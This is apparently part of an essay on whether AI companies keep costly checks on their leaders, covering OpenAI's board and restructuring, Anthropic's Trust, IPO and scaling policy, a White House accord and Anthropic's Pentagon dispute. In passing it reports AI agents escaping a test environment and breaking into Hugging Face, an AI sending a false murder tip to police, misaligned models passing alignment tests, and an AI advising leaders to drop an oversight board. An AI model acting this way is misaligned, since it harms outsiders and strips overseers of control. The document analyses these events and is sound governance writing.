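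Fear has already slowed AI companies down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's break-ins partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Cotra notes that after such incidents, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Concern for their reputations may have played a part. The companies chose to slow down and could choose to speed up again, so this is evidence of caution but not of a binding check.

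Anthropic has moved away from binding itself in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a critic's complaint that the company's newer scaling policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be sensible for a company whose close competitors would carry on if it stopped. A dominant project wouldn't have that justification, but its leaders might want flexibility just as much.

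Project leaders' fear of misaligned AI would fade once they believed they had solved alignment, and current models could make that belief tempting. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most of today's models fairly well aligned and would probably trust one of them over a typical person to work out what the world should become. But he remains very worried about more capable systems, as he explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). A leader with less expertise and more to gain might accept the reassuring evidence about current models and overlook the risk from more capable ones.

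Passing an alignment test is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned AI would probably pass too. Suppose leaders think there is a 20% chance that their AI is misaligned, and an aligned AI always passes. If a misaligned AI would pass only 5% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of misalignment to about 1%, low enough to abolish the board in the earlier example. If a misaligned AI would pass 90% of the time, the chance falls only to 18%, and the leaders should keep the board. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to do well on alignment tests. Leaders who thought a misaligned AI would rarely pass, when it would usually pass, would abolish the board while the chance of misalignment was still 18%.

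Actually solving alignment would remove the same motive. An AI that reliably did what the project's leaders intended would give them loyal, competent critics, and they would no longer need protection from the AI itself. Until then, they couldn't fully trust those critics and would have good reason to let people outside the AI's influence halt the project. Leaders would therefore become more convinced that AI advisers can replace binding checks just as they lost their best selfish reason for keeping those checks.

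A frightened project could write a rule that the board keeps its power until the board itself agrees that alignment is solved. The leaders might accept this rule while they shared the board's doubts. They might not follow it once they lost those doubts, perhaps on the advice of an AI that would be freer without the board.

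## Which checks AI companies have kept when keeping them was costly

No AI company is dominant yet, so none has had to decide whether to keep a check once the company no longer needed other people. The closest evidence comes from companies that still need investors, customers, staff and governments. Those groups can punish a company for dropping a check or for keeping one. When a company keeps a check despite pressure to drop it, that is better evidence of what its leaders want than when it keeps a check those groups demand.

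### OpenAI's board, and the officials who were harder to outvote

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its board could dismiss the chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

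The power to remove a leader is the strongest kind of check, but OpenAI needed its staff and investors more than it needed its board, and they got the leader reinstated after the board removed him. Many employees also held shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. In Myerson's model, by contrast, the ruler's supporters bring him down when he breaks his word.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to loosen its nonprofit's control. A for-profit company would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work. Without some kind of restructuring, a funding round of up to $40 billion could have shrunk to $20 billion. But the attorneys general of Delaware and California can go to court to protect a charity's assets. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

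The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead that October, on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the company's shares and can appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can order OpenAI to hold back a model, even one that meets the company's own standards for release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

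The committee's power is formally binding. However, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, so the two boards were unlikely to disagree. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Outside pressure explains this case better than conviction does. OpenAI had published a plan to give up the check and abandoned the plan only after talking to officials who could sue, and a dominant project could ignore such officials.

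OpenAI has since accepted some costly delays. It paused parts of its development of new models after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 28 September 2026 it halted the rollout of another model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Altman also postponed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Basu also cites a New York Times report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking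 outside systems. Following those warnings would have disrupted the company less than the delays it accepted after the accident.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this form doesn't make directors answer to the public. It therefore created the Trust, which elects most of its board, and barred the trustees from directly holding its stock.

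A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without its consent. The required majority grows over time because the company needs firmer commitments as its technology becomes more powerful, as the Trust's designers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They were trying to address what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check how large the majority now has to be.

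On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to go public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two special shares. One gives the Trust its right to choose directors. The other belongs to a company owned by the seven founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the remaining directors. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%, so they can't normally change any result. If most of the founders can't agree, their special share follows the public vote. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company.

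Anthropic's founders did not have supervoting power before. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, its purpose is to protect them from shareholder pressure. It could let them make either a cautious decision that costs investors money or a reckless one that investors would have stopped.

The Trust has a thin majority on the board. It chooses four of the seven directors, but one of those seats has a special rule, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). When the Trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees vote. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is a founder and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would usually require its members to be independent, but KSL's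 *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board. So the Trust is sure of only three directors, the same number as the founders, and Amodei can help send the choice of the seventh to her own employees, even though the board oversees her. Those employees might side with management, as OpenAI's overwhelmingly did with their chief executive in 2023.

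In early October the Trust had not chosen a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three directors chosen by the Trust, three chosen by stockholders, and an empty seat that the Trust was entitled to fill. The chief executive could break a tie.

Under the filing, the Trust's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They would therefore have to work mainly through the directors they choose. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), however, credits the Trust with the power to stop company decisions. The four current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like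 a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

The Trust's cost to the founders is hard to estimate. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* raised the possibility that the company's unusual structure would delay the sale and lower the price. Reuters nevertheless put the expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, and the shares began trading on 19 November. The founders would lose more if the Trust's directors blocked something they badly wanted, but no such clash has become public.

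Anthropic's founders have been more willing to give up money than control. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the controlling vote. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public good, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*.

The founders' successors will have less freedom. Once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company. This fits the view that leaders want insurance against their successors and will limit them more readily than they limit themselves.

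### Promises to stop, with or without rivals

Anthropic made its best-known promise about its own conduct in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which said it would pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. A new version in February 2026 dropped that promise and instead committed the company to disclosure, through a public list of safety goals and regular risk reports, including the ones METR reviewed. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do together, and much of what the company would once have done alone is now in the second group.

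The company argued in its defence that less careful rivals would set the pace if it paused, but that was just as true in 2023. By 2026 it could have lost far more by keeping the promise, because its models were closer to the abilities that might have triggered a pause.

No one could have done much to punish the change. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to follow their published safety policies and to give reasons for any major revision. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but a company that finds its policy too strict can avoid the penalty by revising the policy before departing from it.

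Under the new policy, TIME reported that month, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This commitment would begin to apply as the company pulled ahead, when most others in the field get weaker. But the leaders decide for themselves whether they are ahead and how large the risk is, so nobody could hold them to it.

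According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's October filing to investors commits the company to hosting outside evaluators but makes other steps to slow progress conditional on the whole industry taking them. The filing also describes AI that helps build its successors as central to the business, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without such AI.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a proposal that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published on 30 November. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

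Such limits need a measure of ability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the next word is as uncertain, on average, as a random pick from ten equally likely words. Better models score lower, so the companies might agree not to go below 8, for example, until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could keep its score at 8 while using reinforcement learning to make the model much better at carrying out plans.

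The proposal has not yet required OpenAI to give anything up, and there is no agreement for the company to break. The proposal may be sincere, but a leader who wanted only to slow down everyone else could also have signed it.

### A commitment with auditors and no penalties

The companies had already made one joint commitment. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

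1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team tests whether this monitoring works and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

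The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding". Signing probably required little sacrifice from the companies, since they were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

The companies are to arrange the outside audits themselves, and the results go to their own directors. *Read the deal* (Rugaber et al., 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised that the boards would review the results independently. But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace any director who sided with the auditors against him. Meta's audits are therefore advisory, in the sense that Zuckerberg would prevail if he rejected their findings.

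Companies have been less keen on mandatory audits. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states, including Massachusetts, to require outside audits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a body to coordinate safety testing and incident reports, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the brokers' system works only because a government agency backs it, and that no such agency backs the AI companies' version.

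The government could still punish the companies, but a company might have got into more trouble for pausing its research than for skipping an audit. Austin recalls that a few weeks before the signing, Trump had threatened the companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down. The morning after the signing, the head of the Federal Trade Commission revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Days later he joined the Super Intelligence Force, the group Trump set up to manage relations with the companies.

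The White House became stricter about one kind of disclosure. In October, after Anthropic revealed that its AI had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, the Super Intelligence Force announced that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional". VandeHei and Allen call this a striking claim of federal authority so soon after Trump endorsed a voluntary system. The episode also suggests that companies' promises may become firmer when an accident embarrasses someone with power over them.

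### The limit that Anthropic paid most to keep

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that an AI company will accept a large cost for a principle. In July 2025 Anthropic won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. The company agreed to most military work but refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

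On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth eventually designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic executives told a court that the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in sales that year.

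Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled one designation unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

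Anthropic could probably have ended the dispute by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms, but it didn't. Refusing had some benefits. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and giving in might have driven away staff who had joined because of the company's principles. Still, a company would be unlikely to provoke its own government as a marketing strategy.

However, the limit restricts a customer much more than it restricts Anthropic's leaders. It stops the Pentagon from using Claude in certain ways, but it doesn't let anyone inspect, delay or overrule what Amodei and his colleagues do with their own models. If anything, it increases their power, because they decide what the customer may do. In the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic also published a looser scaling policy that gave up a limit on its own conduct.

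Of the two refusals, the one concerning fully autonomous weapons may not be permanent. Amodei's main objection was that today's AI isn't reliable enough to control them, so a more reliable model could remove that objection without any change in his principles. He said that mass surveillance of citizens, by contrast, was incompatible with democratic values.

### Conviction or pressure

The favorable reading of these cases is that the people who run AI companies sincerely want limits, because leaders who cared only about money and power would have found easier ways to get them. Anthropic defied the Pentagon and kept its Trust when it sold shares to the public. OpenAI held back models it could have released.

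On the other reading, the companies kept a check when dropping it would have hurt them. Attorneys general protected the OpenAI nonprofit's control. Employees, customers and the public want reassurance, and Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which had no such protector.

As with alignment tests, keeping a check is weak evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would have kept it too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere, and a sincere company would keep a certain check 90% of the time. If outside pressure would make an insincere company keep it 60% of the time, keeping it raises the chance that the company is sincere to only 60%. If the pressure is instead to drop the check, and an insincere company would keep it just 10% of the time, the chance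 rises to 90%. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning is why the Pentagon dispute deserves more weight than the White House accord.

Outside pressure can also work against restraint, so the companies' failures don't prove that their leaders were insincere. Competition made Anthropic's promise to pause harder to keep, and staff and investors defeated OpenAI's board. A dominant project would be free of these pressures as well as those that encourage restraint, and a leader who really wanted limits might find them easier to keep.

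None of these companies has come close to that position. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of Anthropic's funding depend on revenue targets, and Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Anthropic's leaders, like OpenAI's, need many people to keep believing in them. All of the cases therefore test whether companies restrain themselves while they depend on others.

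| Check | Cost of keeping it | What happened | Who could punish its removal | What the case can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI board's power to dismiss Altman | Most of the staff might leave | The board used it and lost within four days | Nobody with enough leverage | Supporters can defeat a binding check |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | Up to $20 billion in funding at risk | Kept, with changes | Two state attorneys general | Legal pressure can preserve a check |
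| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Perhaps a lower share price | Kept, alongside a new founders' vote | Trustees, staff and some investors | Founders will share appointments, but no open clash has tested the Trust |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Falling behind rivals | Replaced by disclosure and a conditional promise to delay | Critics only | Leaders may drop a limit on themselves as it becomes costly |
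| Altman and Brockman's capability limits | None yet | Still a proposal | Nobody | Leaders may accept limits that also bind rivals |
| White House accord | Little | In force since September 2026, without penalties | Perhaps the government, at its discretion | Companies readily accept checks they can control |
| Anthropic's limits on military and surveillance use | Federal business and possibly billions in sales | Kept | Staff and some customers | Leaders will pay a lot to restrain a customer |
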